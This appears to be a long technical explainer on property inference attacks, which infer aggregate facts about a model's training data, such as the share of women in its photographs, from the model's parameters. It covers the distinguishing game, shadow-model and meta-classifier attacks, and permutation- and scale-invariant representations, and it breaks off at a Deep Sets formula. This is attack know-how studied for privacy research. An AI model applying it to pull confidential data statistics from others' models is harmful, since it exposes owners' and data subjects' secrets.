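# Property inference attacks on neural networks: learning about training data and models from their parameters

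## What a property inference attack tries to learn

A property inference attack is an attempt to infer, from a trained machine-learning model, a fact about its training data as a whole that the model's owner did not mean to reveal. Research on these attacks began when Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) extracted such facts from a speech recogniser and an internet traffic classifier in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*.

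Suppose a company trains and publishes a program that labels the person in a photograph as "smiling" or "not smiling". Somebody who downloads it wants to know what share of the faces in the training photographs were women's, although the program has no output for sex. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) uses this example, with a training set of 50,000 pictures and an attacker who has to decide whether 70% of the people in them are men or whether men and women appear in equal numbers. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran attacks of this kind on smile detectors they had trained on celebrity portraits. The answer might interest a competitor curious about how the company gathers its data, or an auditor who suspects that the data under-represents women. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a systematic survey of privacy attacks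 on machine learning, also mentions auditing as a use.

### What the attacker can see

The smile detector is a neural network, made of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in layers. A photograph enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs x using its own weights w, adds its bias b, and applies a fixed function σ, so its output is σ(w·x + b). Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer outputs the classification.

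Before training, the network's weights and biases are random, so its verdicts are useless. During training, the company runs labelled photographs through the network in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce the errors. These numbers are the model's parameters, and they stay fixed once training ends. Every photograph contributed to their final values, though the parameters contain no photographs. A training set with few women produces somewhat different values than one with many, and the attacker looks for that difference.

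What the attacker can observe depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send in pictures and read the answers, as with a model that a company hosts in the cloud. Some services return a confidence score for every possible answer, while others return only the top answer, which gives the attacker less information. With white-box access, the attacker can read the architecture (the number and size of the layers) and every weight and bias. Salem and colleagues use the term "grey-box" for anything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) describes an attack that uses only the architecture and parameters, not the activations, which are the values that neurons take on when a particular picture passes through.

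White-box access is common. The clearest example is the open-weight model, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) define as one whose parameters anyone can download and adapt, and which its developer cannot recall after release. Developers usually do not release the training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases comes with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Outsiders can therefore study the parameters without seeing the training data.

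A phone's user also has access to the models that run on it, although extracting them takes some skill. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, including the filters that sort incoming text messages, and found unencrypted learned parameters in 368 of them. For Android, the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a study in which researchers analyzed more than 200,000 apps and extracted 16,500 models.

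### Facts about a data set and facts about a person

In this literature, a property is a fact about a whole training set or about how the owner trained the model. The most common kind is a proportion. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, define it using a yes-or-no function f of a single record. For example, in a dataset of faces, f could be 1 if the face is a woman's and 0 if it is not. The average of f over the training set is the property ratio, usually written α. If 15,000 of 50,000 faces are women's, α is 0.3.

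The attribute does not have to be a field in the data. Chase and colleagues consider a spam filter trained on a company's internal emails and ask what fraction of those emails were negative in tone. The data does not record tone, but a separate program can compute it from the words. The attribute also need not have an obvious connection to the model's task. For example, it could be a person's sex when the model's task is to detect smiles. Some properties are not proportions. In a network of scientific papers that cite one another, the average number of links per paper describes the whole network and can't be found by asking a yes-or-no question about a single paper.

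Owners have reasons to keep such facts private. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) imagine a lender whose loan-scoring model reveals the racial make-up of its historical records. Chase and colleagues mention a financial company that would share a fraud detector but not its volume of each type of transaction. Stock and colleagues mention a dating app whose customers' ages would interest a rival.

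Two better-known attacks target single records. In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. This alone can be damaging, since learning that someone's record was in a training set of diabetes patients reveals their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record and wants the missing value. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) give the example of an attacker who knows some of a patient's medical details and uses a model trained on similar records to infer the patient's genotype. Against the smile detector, a membership attacker would try to learn whether a particular portrait was among the 50,000, and an attribute attacker might try to infer the age of one person in the training set. A property attacker wants to know the share of women in the training set and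 may learn nothing about any single face.

For that reason, *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) plays down property inference as a threat to individuals' privacy. That judgement depends on whose secrets one considers. The terminology has also caused confusion, because some earlier papers used "attribute inference" for attacks on whole data sets.

### A game with a secret coin

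Suri and Evans defined exactly when a property inference attack succeeds by borrowing a technique from cryptography, a game between two players whose rules fix what each of them knows. Yeom and colleagues had already written such a game for membership inference. In their game, a trainer draws a data set, trains a model on it, and then flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is. In Suri and Evans's game, the trainer flips the coin before training to decide what data the model learns from, and the attacker receives no record.

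Three things are public before play begins. D is a source of labelled data, such as face photographs in general with a note of who is smiling. G0 and G1 are two transformations, rules that change the mix of what comes out of D. Applying them gives the two candidate distributions, G0(D) and G1(D): in the smile case, a source in which 30% of the faces are women's and a source in which 50% are. Then:

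1. The trainer secretly flips a fair coin and calls the result b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The trainer draws a training set S from G0(D) if b is 0, and from G1(D) if b is 1.
3. The trainer trains a model M on S.
4. The trainer gives the attacker access to M, either white-box or black-box.
5. The attacker applies some procedure H to M and announces a guess, b̂ = H(M). The attacker wins if b̂ equals b.

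The coin toss represents the attacker's uncertainty between two hypotheses, not how companies choose their training data. Because the coin is fair, a blind guess is right half the time. The attacker never sees S and has no influence on the training. Chase and colleagues study a stronger attacker who adds doctored records to the training data beforehand, a case Suri and Evans leave aside. Suri and Evans do let the attacker know D, which is a substantial assumption in the attacker's favor. In their experiments, the attacker has a sample of data from the same source as the trainer's, with no overlap between the two.

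Suri and Evans illustrate the game with a spam filter, an example they adapt from Chase and colleagues. D is now a source of emails, each with a label for spam or not spam. Under G0 an email drawn at random has a probability of 0.8 of being negative in tone, and under G1 a probability of 0.5. Both versions have the same form,

α · (negative emails) + (1 − α) · (other emails),

with α at 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other. A negative email looks just the same in both versions; only the frequency with which such emails turn up has changed. The trainer flips the coin, draws the emails, trains the filter and hands it over, and the attacker has to say "80%" or "50%". The stakes in the story are commercial. If the tone of internal mail turns sour near the end of a financial quarter, an outsider might conclude that the company is doing worse than expected.

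One correct guess proves little, since a coin would manage it half the time. Suri and Evans therefore score a procedure H by its advantage:

Adv = | Pr[b̂ = 0 when b = 0] − Pr[b̂ = 0 when b = 1] |

The advantage is the difference between how often the attacker answers "80%" when that is true and how often the attacker gives that answer when it is false. Suppose the game runs for 200 rounds, 100 with each source. The attacker says "80%" for 85 of the filters from the 80% source and 25 of those from the 50% source, so the advantage is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. An attacker who ignored the filter and always said "80%" would score 1 − 1 = 0. The bars around the formula keep the result from being negative, because an attacker who is reliably wrong could reverse every answer and be reliably right.

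Most experiments instead report distinguishing accuracy, the share of rounds in which the attacker picks the right candidate distribution. In the invented example, the attacker is right 85 + 75 = 160 times out of 200, or 80%. If the coin is fair and the attacker does no worse than chance, the two measures are interchangeable because the advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one, which here is again 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. Salem and colleagues note that, with two options, the advantage under even odds bounds the advantage under any other odds, which is a reason to keep the coin fair even when one hypothesis is more likely in practice.

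### Why "distribution inference"

The trainer's 80% is the share of negative emails in the source, not in the training set drawn from it. A training set of 1,000 emails from the 80% version will contain about 800 negative ones, but chance can easily move the count by a dozen or two. If the set contains 787, the right answer in the game is still "80%". Suri and Evans regard this as the main difference from record-level attacks. Membership and attribute inference concern the particular records in S, whereas property inference concerns the distribution that produced them, hence the name "distribution inference". Differential privacy also concerns individual records, since it guarantees that adding or removing one barely changes what training produces.

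The new name was adopted gradually, and both terms are still in use. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021), a shorter version of the same work, uses "distribution inference" in its title but "property inference" in its text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats the terms as synonyms in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as does *QuanText* (2026), a paper on sharing text data safely. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) still uses the game, measuring a defence by how much it lowers the attacker's accuracy.

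Defining the attack in terms of distributions makes it hard to tell apart from ordinary machine learning, which also aims to learn about a distribution. A spam filter is useful only because it reflects what spam looks like, and a company that shares one expects outsiders to discover which combinations of words indicate spam. Suri and Evans acknowledge this difficulty and address it by making the general knowledge public. Both players know D, G0 and G1, so the attacker does not succeed merely by learning what emails are like or how spam differs from other mail. The attacker must discover which of the two versions of the distribution the trainer used. The mathematics does not determine whether the owner would mind losing that secret, because the attacker can have the same advantage whether the versions differ in something trivial or something ruinous.

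Suri and Evans acknowledge that the definition requires the attacker to start with two hypotheses. If 65% of the source's emails were negative, a procedure built to choose between 80% and 50% would still return one of those figures, and it would be wrong. Suri and Evans respond that the attacker needs only hypotheses worth testing, and that any property inference attack requires some prior idea of the property. The limit of two hypotheses is easier to relax. Stock and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare for any number of candidates in the same way as for two, and Salem and colleagues cite a version of the game with more than two distributions.

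An attacker may also estimate the property's value directly instead of choosing between hypotheses. Suri and Evans did this with the network of scientific papers, training a procedure to output the average number of links per paper for networks whose true average ranged from 9 to 17. Its mean squared error was 0.39, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 links. The game counts guesses only as right or wrong, so it cannot score an estimate of 12.6 when the true value is 13, and attacks of this sort need a separate measure of success.

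## The basic attack: shadow models and a classifier that reads them

To win the game that Suri and Evans defined, the attacker needs a procedure that turns a model into a guess. Ateniese and colleagues had already described one in a 2013 preprint, published in the *International Journal of Security and Networks* in 2015. They wanted to know what a company could learn about a rival's training data by taking its product apart. If two companies sell speech recognisers built on the same well-known algorithm and one works better, the difference probably lies in the recordings used to train it.

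A person can't tell by looking at a speech recognition model's parameters whether its training data came from speakers with a particular accent. The attacker therefore trains many shadow models on known data, some with the property and some without it, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find how the parameters of the two groups differ.

### The recipe

Let P be the property, for example "men and women are equally represented in these medical records". The attack then runs as follows:

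1. Build data sets D1 to Dn, roughly half of which have P, and label each one "P" or "not P".
2. Train a model on each data set, with the same algorithm that produced the target model.
3. Turn each model into one or more feature vectors, which are lists of numbers copied from inside the model. Give every vector the label of the data set behind it.
4. Put all the labelled vectors into one table and train a classifier on it. This is the meta-classifier.
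5. Turn the target model into feature vectors in the same way and run the meta-classifier on them.

In the third step, a model that yields forty vectors adds forty rows to the table, all with the same label, so the table's size is a poor indication of how many models the attacker trained.

The models from the second step are now called shadow models. Ateniese and colleagues do not use the term, which appears in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), where the attacker trains imitation models to detect single records. Stock and colleagues describe nearly the same property inference attack as the original, but with several shadow models for each data set. Training starts from random values, so two models trained on identical data can end up with different parameters. With several examples of each kind, the meta-classifier has a chance to learn which differences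 come from the property and which come from the random start. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a version of the attack for language models, in which attackers fine-tune shadow models on data with controlled property ratios and learn to predict the ratio from features of each model's output.

### What the attacker needs

Ateniese and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the owner used and has complete access to the trained model. They defend these assumptions by pointing out that vendors advertise their algorithms, as the maker of the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking did, and often ship the classifier inside the software they sell, where a skilled attacker can extract it.

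The attacker also has to collect recordings, emails or network traffic similar to the owner's, and has to know which of them have the property. Stock and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker holds part of the training data or knows the distribution it came from. Their attacker also knows settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which help in imitating the owner's model closely. Berthold's master's thesis, *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (2025), calls closely matching data a very strong assumption, since a real attacker may have nothing that mirrors the owner's source. The 2013 experiments did not test such a mismatch, because the attacker's models and the models under attack drew on the same collection of data.

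The attacker also needs computing power. Ateniese and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try one property after another by brute force, but each new property needs new data sets and new shadow models. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), the baseline for a black-box version of the attack on models trained on census records used 32 shadow models for each candidate ratio and took 12.8 hours. It told a 5% share of Black people from a 15% share with 86% accuracy, but it told a 30% share of women from a 50% share with only 51% accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

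### Detecting an accent

Ateniese and colleagues first tested whether they could tell if a speech recogniser had been trained only on speech from English speakers with Indian accents. The recogniser was a set of hidden Markov models, one for each phoneme, a basic speech sound of a language. A hidden Markov model represents a sequence as a chain of states that a listener cannot observe directly. In speech, the states are the successive parts of a phoneme. At each moment the speaker either stays in the current part or moves to the next, with certain probabilities, and each part tends to produce certain sounds.

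The software first cuts the sound into short slices and describes each slice with numbers that capture how its energy spreads across pitches. For each of 25 such numbers, the model stores the mean and variance for a given part of a phoneme. The training software first sets these values from an average over all the recordings and then refines them, so Ateniese and colleagues expected them to retain some trace of who was speaking.

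They gathered 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, a public collection labelled with each speaker's age range, sex and dialect, and grouped them by dialect. To keep the meta-classifier from picking up differences between microphones, they chose recordings made with similar equipment and reduced the background noise. They then trained some recognisers only on Indian speakers and others only on non-Indian speakers, without including accent labels in the training data. The feature vector for each phoneme consisted of its name, the 25 means and the 25 variances.

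The meta-classifier was a decision tree, which sorts a row by applying a series of tests, such as whether a certain variance exceeds some threshold. The algorithm that builds the tree places the most informative tests near the top. The second variance was one of the most informative numbers because its typical values differed clearly between the two kinds of recogniser.

The tree's training table had 5,420 rows, half of them from Indian-accent recognisers. In the test, the tree correctly labelled 220 of 242 Indian-accent rows and 702 of 774 other rows, or about 91% of each. There were more than three times as many other rows, so the 72 it wrongly labelled Indian made up about a quarter of the 292 rows with that label. The tree was also unwieldy, with more than 800 nodes.

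Ateniese and colleagues suspected that some phonemes reveal an accent much better than others. To find them, they trained 100 recognisers without Indian speakers and one reference recogniser on Indian speakers alone. For each phoneme, they compared the distributions stored in the two kinds of recogniser using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They kept the five phonemes with the largest average divergence and rebuilt the meta-classifier from those alone. The tree shrank to 21 nodes and labelled 306 of 314 test rows correctly (97%).

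### Detecting Google traffic

In the second experiment, the models under attack sorted internet connections into web traffic and DNS traffic, the lookups that translate a site's name into a numerical address. The data came from a national network operator's logs, which record details such as each connection's duration and its numbers of packets and bytes. Ateniese and colleagues removed the source and destination addresses, then tried to infer whether the web traffic in the training set had gone to Google's search engine.

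The classifier was a support vector machine. It treats each connection as a point, with one coordinate for each recorded fact, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Only the points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. The finished model stores these points, so it contains some of its training records outright, unlike a neural network.

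Ateniese and colleagues trained 70 shadow models on general DNS traffic plus web traffic. For 35 models, the web traffic consisted only of connections to Google search, and for the other 35 it included none. The feature vectors were the models' support vectors, and the meta-classifier was again a decision tree. They evaluated it by cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. The tree correctly labelled 2,312 of 2,413 support vectors from the Google models and 2,786 of 2,878 from the others.

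The table below gives the results of all three tests, with rates computed from the published counts. Its last column shows how often an attacker would be right by always giving the more common answer.

| Test | Correct on rows with the property | Correct on rows without it | Correct overall | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent, all phonemes | 220 of 242 (90.9%) | 702 of 774 (90.7%) | 90.7% | 76.2% |
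| Accent, five phonemes | 169 of 175 (96.6%) | 137 of 139 (98.6%) | 97.5% | 55.7% |
| Google traffic | 2,312 of 2,413 (95.8%) | 2,786 of 2,878 (96.8%) | 96.4% | 54.4% |

The summaries that Ateniese and colleagues printed beside their counts agree with the first row only. For the five-phoneme test, the summary swaps the two classes, giving 98.6% correct for the Indian-accent rows and 96.6% for the others. For Google traffic, it gives 93.2% correct for the Google models' rows and 96.2% for the others, which would make 94.8% overall. The discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion that the rows carry a strong signal.

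### Rows are not models

These percentages are calculated over individual phonemes or support vectors, but an attacker wants to classify a whole model. The 5,291 rows in the Google experiment came from 70 models, about 76 rows each. Ateniese and colleagues don't report how many recognisers they used in the speech test, but English has around forty phonemes, so the first test's 1,016 rows correspond to roughly 25 recognisers. Rows from the same recogniser are not independent evidence, because the same speakers' recordings shaped all of them.

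The success rate per model could be higher than the rate per row. Ateniese and colleagues give no rule for combining the labels of a model's rows, but an obvious one is a majority vote. With five phonemes, the vote is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong. If the 314 rows of the second speech test had come from complete recognisers, the eight errors among them could have made the vote wrong for at most two recognisers.

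On the other hand, the way the tests divided the rows could have made the meta-classifier look more accurate, because it may have been trained on other rows from the models it was tested on. In the five-phoneme test, each recogniser should contribute five rows, but the number of rows without the property is 139, which is not a multiple of five. Some recognisers therefore probably had only some of their rows in the test set, and the rest may have been in the training set. In the Google experiment, the cross-validation divided the support vectors and not the models, so the tree could be tested on one support vector after training on dozens of others from the same model. The percentages are therefore not distinguishing accuracies in the sense of the game, where each round involves a newly trained model and one guess.

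### Strongly biased training sets

Ateniese and colleagues concede that their training sets were strongly biased and that they studied only simple yes-or-no properties. A speech recogniser trained on only Indian speakers, or on no Indian speakers, would probably perform badly and would be unlikely to reach the market. They could not get legal permission to attack commercial products, so they attacked open-source software that used the same algorithms. They think attacking real products would only require preparing data sets with more complex properties. Their experiments do not support that claim, because they never tested whether the attack could distinguish proportions as close as 30% and 50%.

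In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) question whether such results count as leaks. They object that earlier property inference attacks recover only traits that characterise an entire class, and they doubt that hiding such traits in a good classifier is possible or desirable. The Google experiment fits their description. Half of the shadow models saw no web traffic except Google's, so they learned what web traffic looks like from Google alone. Melis and colleagues instead looked for traits unrelated to the task, such as whether the people in a sex classifier's training photographs wear glasses. The accent experiment is a less clear case, because a speech recogniser needs to know how its speakers pronounce each phoneme, but its task is to find the words, not to identify the accent.

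Berthold points out that yes-or-no answers also give little information. An attacker who learns that a data set contains more men than women still does not know whether the share of men is 51% or 95%.

### Why the method suits these models and not neural networks

In both experiments, every number in a row has a meaning fixed before training. The third mean for a given phoneme describes the same aspect of the same sound in every recogniser. The states of each phoneme also run from the beginning of the sound to the end, so their order is the same in every recogniser. In every model's support vectors, the column for packets holds the number of packets. The decision tree can therefore learn a rule about one column and apply it to any model.

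Ateniese and colleagues introduce their idea with a neural network, though they do not attack one. The toy network has eight inputs, three hidden neurons and eight outputs, and it learns to reproduce an input in which exactly one of the eight values is 1. After training, the hidden neurons' outputs, rounded to 0 or 1, form a different three-digit code for each of the eight inputs. Ateniese and colleagues conclude that someone could tell the number of training examples by inspecting the network. But the values they show are activations, mislabeled as weights in their caption, and computing them requires running the inputs through the network.

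The example also shows the difficulty with neural networks. In the run shown, the first input has the code 100. The task doesn't favor that code over 010, and a network that started from other random values could learn a different assignment and work equally well. A rule about "the second hidden neuron" would then refer to something different in each shadow model. The weights have the same problem because reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry.

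The number of parameters makes the attack harder still. The simplest way to turn a neural network into a feature vector is to list all its parameters in one row. Even a small network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and two outputs has 3,298 parameters, so 70 shadow models would give the meta-classifier 70 rows with 3,298 columns each. The support vector machines had given it thousands of rows with a few columns. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), a survey, reports that the 2013 method did not work well on deep networks. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* traces that argument to the 2018 work of Ganju and colleagues, who attributed this to the networks' complexity and their thousands of parameters. Ganju and colleagues kept the method's overall structure but changed the third step, which turns a model into input for the classifier.

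## Why the order of neurons gets in the way

In *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*, Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018) attacked fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Permutation symmetry makes such networks hard to analyze from a plain list of parameters.

### Swapping two neurons

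The example network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. The hidden neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The table shows the network's calculations for the input (2, 1). A hidden neuron's outgoing weight is the weight on its connection to the output neuron.

| Hidden neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Output | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the result |
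|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 3.5, −0.6 | −0.4 | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| C | −1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The output neuron adds the three contributions and its own bias of 1, which gives 8 − 6 + 3 + 1 = 6. Listing the hidden neurons' weights and biases, then the output neuron's, gives 13 numbers:

1, 2, 0, 3.5, −0.6, −0.4, −1, 1, 2, 2, −1, 3, 1

Now let A and B change places, each taking its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight with it:

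3.5, −0.6, −0.4, 1, 2, 0, −1, 1, 2, −1, 2, 3, 1

Eight of the 13 positions hold a different number, but the network still outputs −6 + 8 + 3 + 1 = 6. The two lists give the same output for every other input too, because the output neuron adds the same terms in a different order. The outgoing weights have to move with their neurons. Otherwise, B's output of 6 would be multiplied by 2 and A's output of 4 by −1, and the network would output 12.

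*Visualization of Permutation Symmetry* (Jacobson, 2024) draws the same operation on a matrix, a grid of numbers with one row for each neuron in a layer and one column for each of its inputs. Swapping two hidden neurons swaps two rows of their own layer's matrix and the two matching columns of the next layer's. *swap and scale*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the column swap as undoing the row swap. The post also cites a 1994 paper by Kurkova and Kainen on networks that compute the same function, so the topic is much older than property inference.

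Three neurons can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and n neurons in n! orders. The hidden layers can be reordered independently, so their counts multiply. Berthold's thesis attacks networks with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, the same as those of Ganju and colleagues. Such a network has 32! × 16! × 8! equivalent orderings, or about 2.2 × 10^53, although it has only about 17,000 parameters when its inputs are the 509 columns of Berthold's census data. The count grows faster than geometrically, because a 33rd neuron in the first layer would multiply it by 33, and a 34th by another 34. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, understates this growth by describing it as geometric. The inputs and outputs add nothing to the count because their order is fixed. For example, if the first input is a person's age in one model, it is the age in every model.

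### What a flat list does to the meta-classifier

Stock and colleagues point out that the attacker trains each shadow model separately, so the models' neurons most likely end up in different orders. Each shadow model therefore gives the meta-classifier an example of only one arbitrary ordering out of 2.2 × 10^53. The attacker trains hundreds or thousands of models, according to the blog post *On the Risks of Distribution Inference*. Berthold trained 2,304 for each answer the meta-classifier could give.

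Suppose, as an invented example, that every smile detector develops one neuron, among the 32 in its first layer, that responds to long hair, and that a training set with more women raises one of that neuron's weights from 0.2 to 0.8. If the neuron always came first, one column of the table would differ by 0.6 on average between the two groups of shadow models. But the neuron is equally likely to be in any of the 32 places, so the average difference in that column shrinks to 0.6 / 32, or about 0.02. If the weights in the column have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each group has 500 shadow models, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.03 through chance alone, which is enough to hide a difference of 0.02.

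A more flexible meta-classifier could learn to detect the telltale neuron in every place, but it would have to learn each place separately. Out of 1,000 shadow models, only about 31 would have the neuron in any given place. A post on NVIDIA's developer blog compares the problem to recognising images, where a good classifier should still recognise an object that has moved a little to one side. A fully connected network that reads flat lists isn't built to ignore the order of neurons, so it treats equivalent versions of a network as different and generalises less well. The attacker could shuffle the neurons of each shadow model to produce extra rows without training more models. Those rows would teach the meta-classifier that order is irrelevant, but they would add no new evidence about the property.

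Some signals survive any reordering. The output neuron's bias always has the same position in the list, and the average of a layer's weights does not depend on their order. This may be why flat lists sometimes work. In *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo (2021) fed flat lists to a simple neural network to infer whether men made up at least 70% of a training set. The target models detected open mouths in celebrity portraits. They were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image before the fully connected layers. For each of nine designs, the researchers trained 1,800 shadow models on 2,000 portraits apiece, using 1,500 of the models to train the meta-classifier, 100 to tune it and 200 to test it. The attack did clearly better than guessing on every design, including the largest, whose fully connected layers of 120 and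 84 neurons alone allow more than 10^325 orderings. Having so many orderings therefore makes the property harder to infer but does not hide it completely.

### Sorting the neurons

One remedy is to put every network into a standard order, called a canonical form, before listing its parameters. In a thesis, Ganju sorts the list and also normalises it, which usually means rescaling numbers to a common range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* that the sorting depends on the magnitude of the sum of each neuron's weights.

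In the small network, the incoming weights of A add up to 3, those of B to 2.9 and those of C to 0. Sorting the neurons by this sum, largest first, gives the order A, B, C. The swapped list starts with B, so the attacker moves A's three numbers to the front and rearranges the output neuron's weights to match, from −1, 2, 3 to 2, −1, 3. This recovers the original list, and the same procedure converts all six possible orderings to this one.

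With several hidden layers, the attacker repeats this for each layer, rearranging the columns of the next layer's matrix to match. The sum of a neuron's incoming weights is convenient to sort by because it stays the same when those weights are rearranged, so sorting one layer doesn't affect the order of the next. A neuron's first weight would be a poor choice, since it depends on which neuron comes first in the previous layer.

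Sorensen (2020), in a Harvard undergraduate thesis, also uses a sorted order to identify networks that differ only in neuron order. One of Sorensen's interests is averaging the weights of several networks, which fails badly when their neurons are in different orders. Averaging the two lists above, number by number, turns A and B into two identical neurons, each with weights 2.25 and 0.7, a bias of −0.2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. For the input (2, 1), the averaged network outputs 9, although both original networks output 6.

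Sorting has a weakness, which the near-tie between A and B makes visible. Suppose a little more training changes B's second weight from −0.6 to −0.4 and nothing else. For the input (2, 1), the output moves from 6 to 5.8, so the network behaves almost as before. But B's weights now add up to 3.1, which puts B ahead of A:

| | Sorted list |
|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 0, 3.5, −0.6, −0.4, −1, 1, 2, 2, −1, 3, 1 |
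| After | 3.5, −0.4, −0.4, 1, 2, 0, −1, 1, 2, −1, 2, 3, 1 |

Without sorting, one number would have changed by 0.2. With sorting, eight numbers change, two of them by 3. A meta-classifier would receive two very different rows for two nearly identical networks. *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, a page of research notes, suggests requiring that networks close to each other have canonical versions that are also close, which would rule this out. Sorting by sums does not meet this requirement. In a layer of 32 neurons, some sums are likely to be close together, so small differences between shadow models can easily change the order.

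Even without near-ties, sorting may not line up neurons that do the same job in different models. It gives the same list for two copies of one network with their neurons rearranged, but shadow models are trained separately, so the neuron with the third-largest sum might respond to hair in one and to the corners of the mouth in another. Sorting guarantees only that the third block of numbers always belongs to the neuron with the third-largest sum. An unsorted list doesn't guarantee even that, and sorted lists did better than unsorted ones in the 2018 experiments.

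### Treating the network as a graph

Ganju's thesis also represents the network as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). The natural way is to make each neuron a node that carries its bias and each connection an edge that carries its weight. Neuron B then becomes a node with the value −0.4, two incoming edges with the values 3.5 and −0.6, and an outgoing edge with the value −1. The graph is the same whether B is drawn above or below A, so the attacker doesn't have to choose an order.

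The meta-classifier then has to read a graph instead of a list. Later work, including *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, does this by message passing. Each node receives a message from every neighbour, computed by the same formula from the neighbour's value and the edge's weight. The node uses the sum of these messages to update its own value. After a few rounds, the meta-classifier combines the values of all the nodes into a guess.

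The order of the neurons doesn't matter because their messages are added together. For example, if each message is the neighbour's bias times the weight of the edge, the output neuron receives 0 × 2 = 0 from A, −0.4 × −1 = 0.4 from B and 2 × 3 = 6 from C, which add up to 6.4 in any order. In practice, the meta-classifier learns the formula during training. The small change to B's weight that reordered the sorted list would change one edge by 0.2 and leave everything else unchanged.

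The input and output nodes need labels, because their order does matter. Without labels, the meta-classifier could not distinguish a network that relies on age from one that relies on income. In the thesis, the graph and the sorted list worked better than the plain list, but a third representation, which treats the network as a group of sets, worked best.

### Rescaling a neuron

Rescaling a neuron's weights, like reordering neurons, can change a network's parameters without changing what it computes. If neuron B's incoming weights and bias are doubled to 7, −1.2 and −0.8, its output for the input (2, 1) doubles from 6 to 12. Halving its outgoing weight from −1 to −0.5 then keeps its contribution to the result at −6.

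This works for every input because ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive number c, so dividing the outgoing weights by c cancels the change exactly. A negative c fails because it would turn a positive sum into a negative one, which ReLU replaces with 0. The same rule holds for Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with 0. Berthold uses Leaky ReLU networks to stay comparable with earlier attacks. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* lists related symmetries for other common functions. With tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric around zero, reversing the sign of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

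A network has a finite number of orderings, but c can be any positive number and can differ for each hidden neuron. In Berthold's networks, with 56 hidden neurons, the owner could therefore choose 56 factors freely and get infinitely many parameter lists for the same function.

Rescaling also interferes with sorting. Doubling B's incoming weights raises their sum from 2.9 to 5.8, which moves B ahead of A. An attacker can prevent this before sorting by dividing each neuron's incoming weights and bias by its largest absolute incoming weight, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. The original B and the doubled B then both have incoming weights of 1 and about −0.17, a bias of about −0.11 and an outgoing weight of −3.5.

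A graph removes the problem of order but not of scale, because the doubled B has different numbers on its node and edges. The simple message used above is unaffected, since −0.8 × −0.5 is still 0.4, but most formulas that a meta-classifier might learn would give different results. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* therefore builds the scaling symmetries into the message passing.

If an attacker's shadow models closely imitate the target, the scale of the neurons is probably a smaller problem than their order. Models that draw their starting weights from the same range and train in the same way should end up with neurons on broadly similar scales, but the order of the neurons is arbitrary from the start. Scale becomes a bigger problem if the owner deliberately rescales the neurons before releasing the model, a defence that Ganju and colleagues proposed.

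## Treating each layer as a set of neurons

The representation that worked best for Ganju treats each layer as an unordered set of neurons, so it needs neither a standard order nor a graph. The attacker leaves the neurons in whatever order they arrive and uses a meta-classifier that combines them by addition, which gives the same total in any order. The design comes from *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017), which covers machine learning on sets in general, such as the galaxies in a cluster or the points in a three-dimensional scan.

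### Functions that ignore order

Some calculations depend on which items go in but not on their order. The average age of a group of people is one example. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every function f of this kind has the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ),

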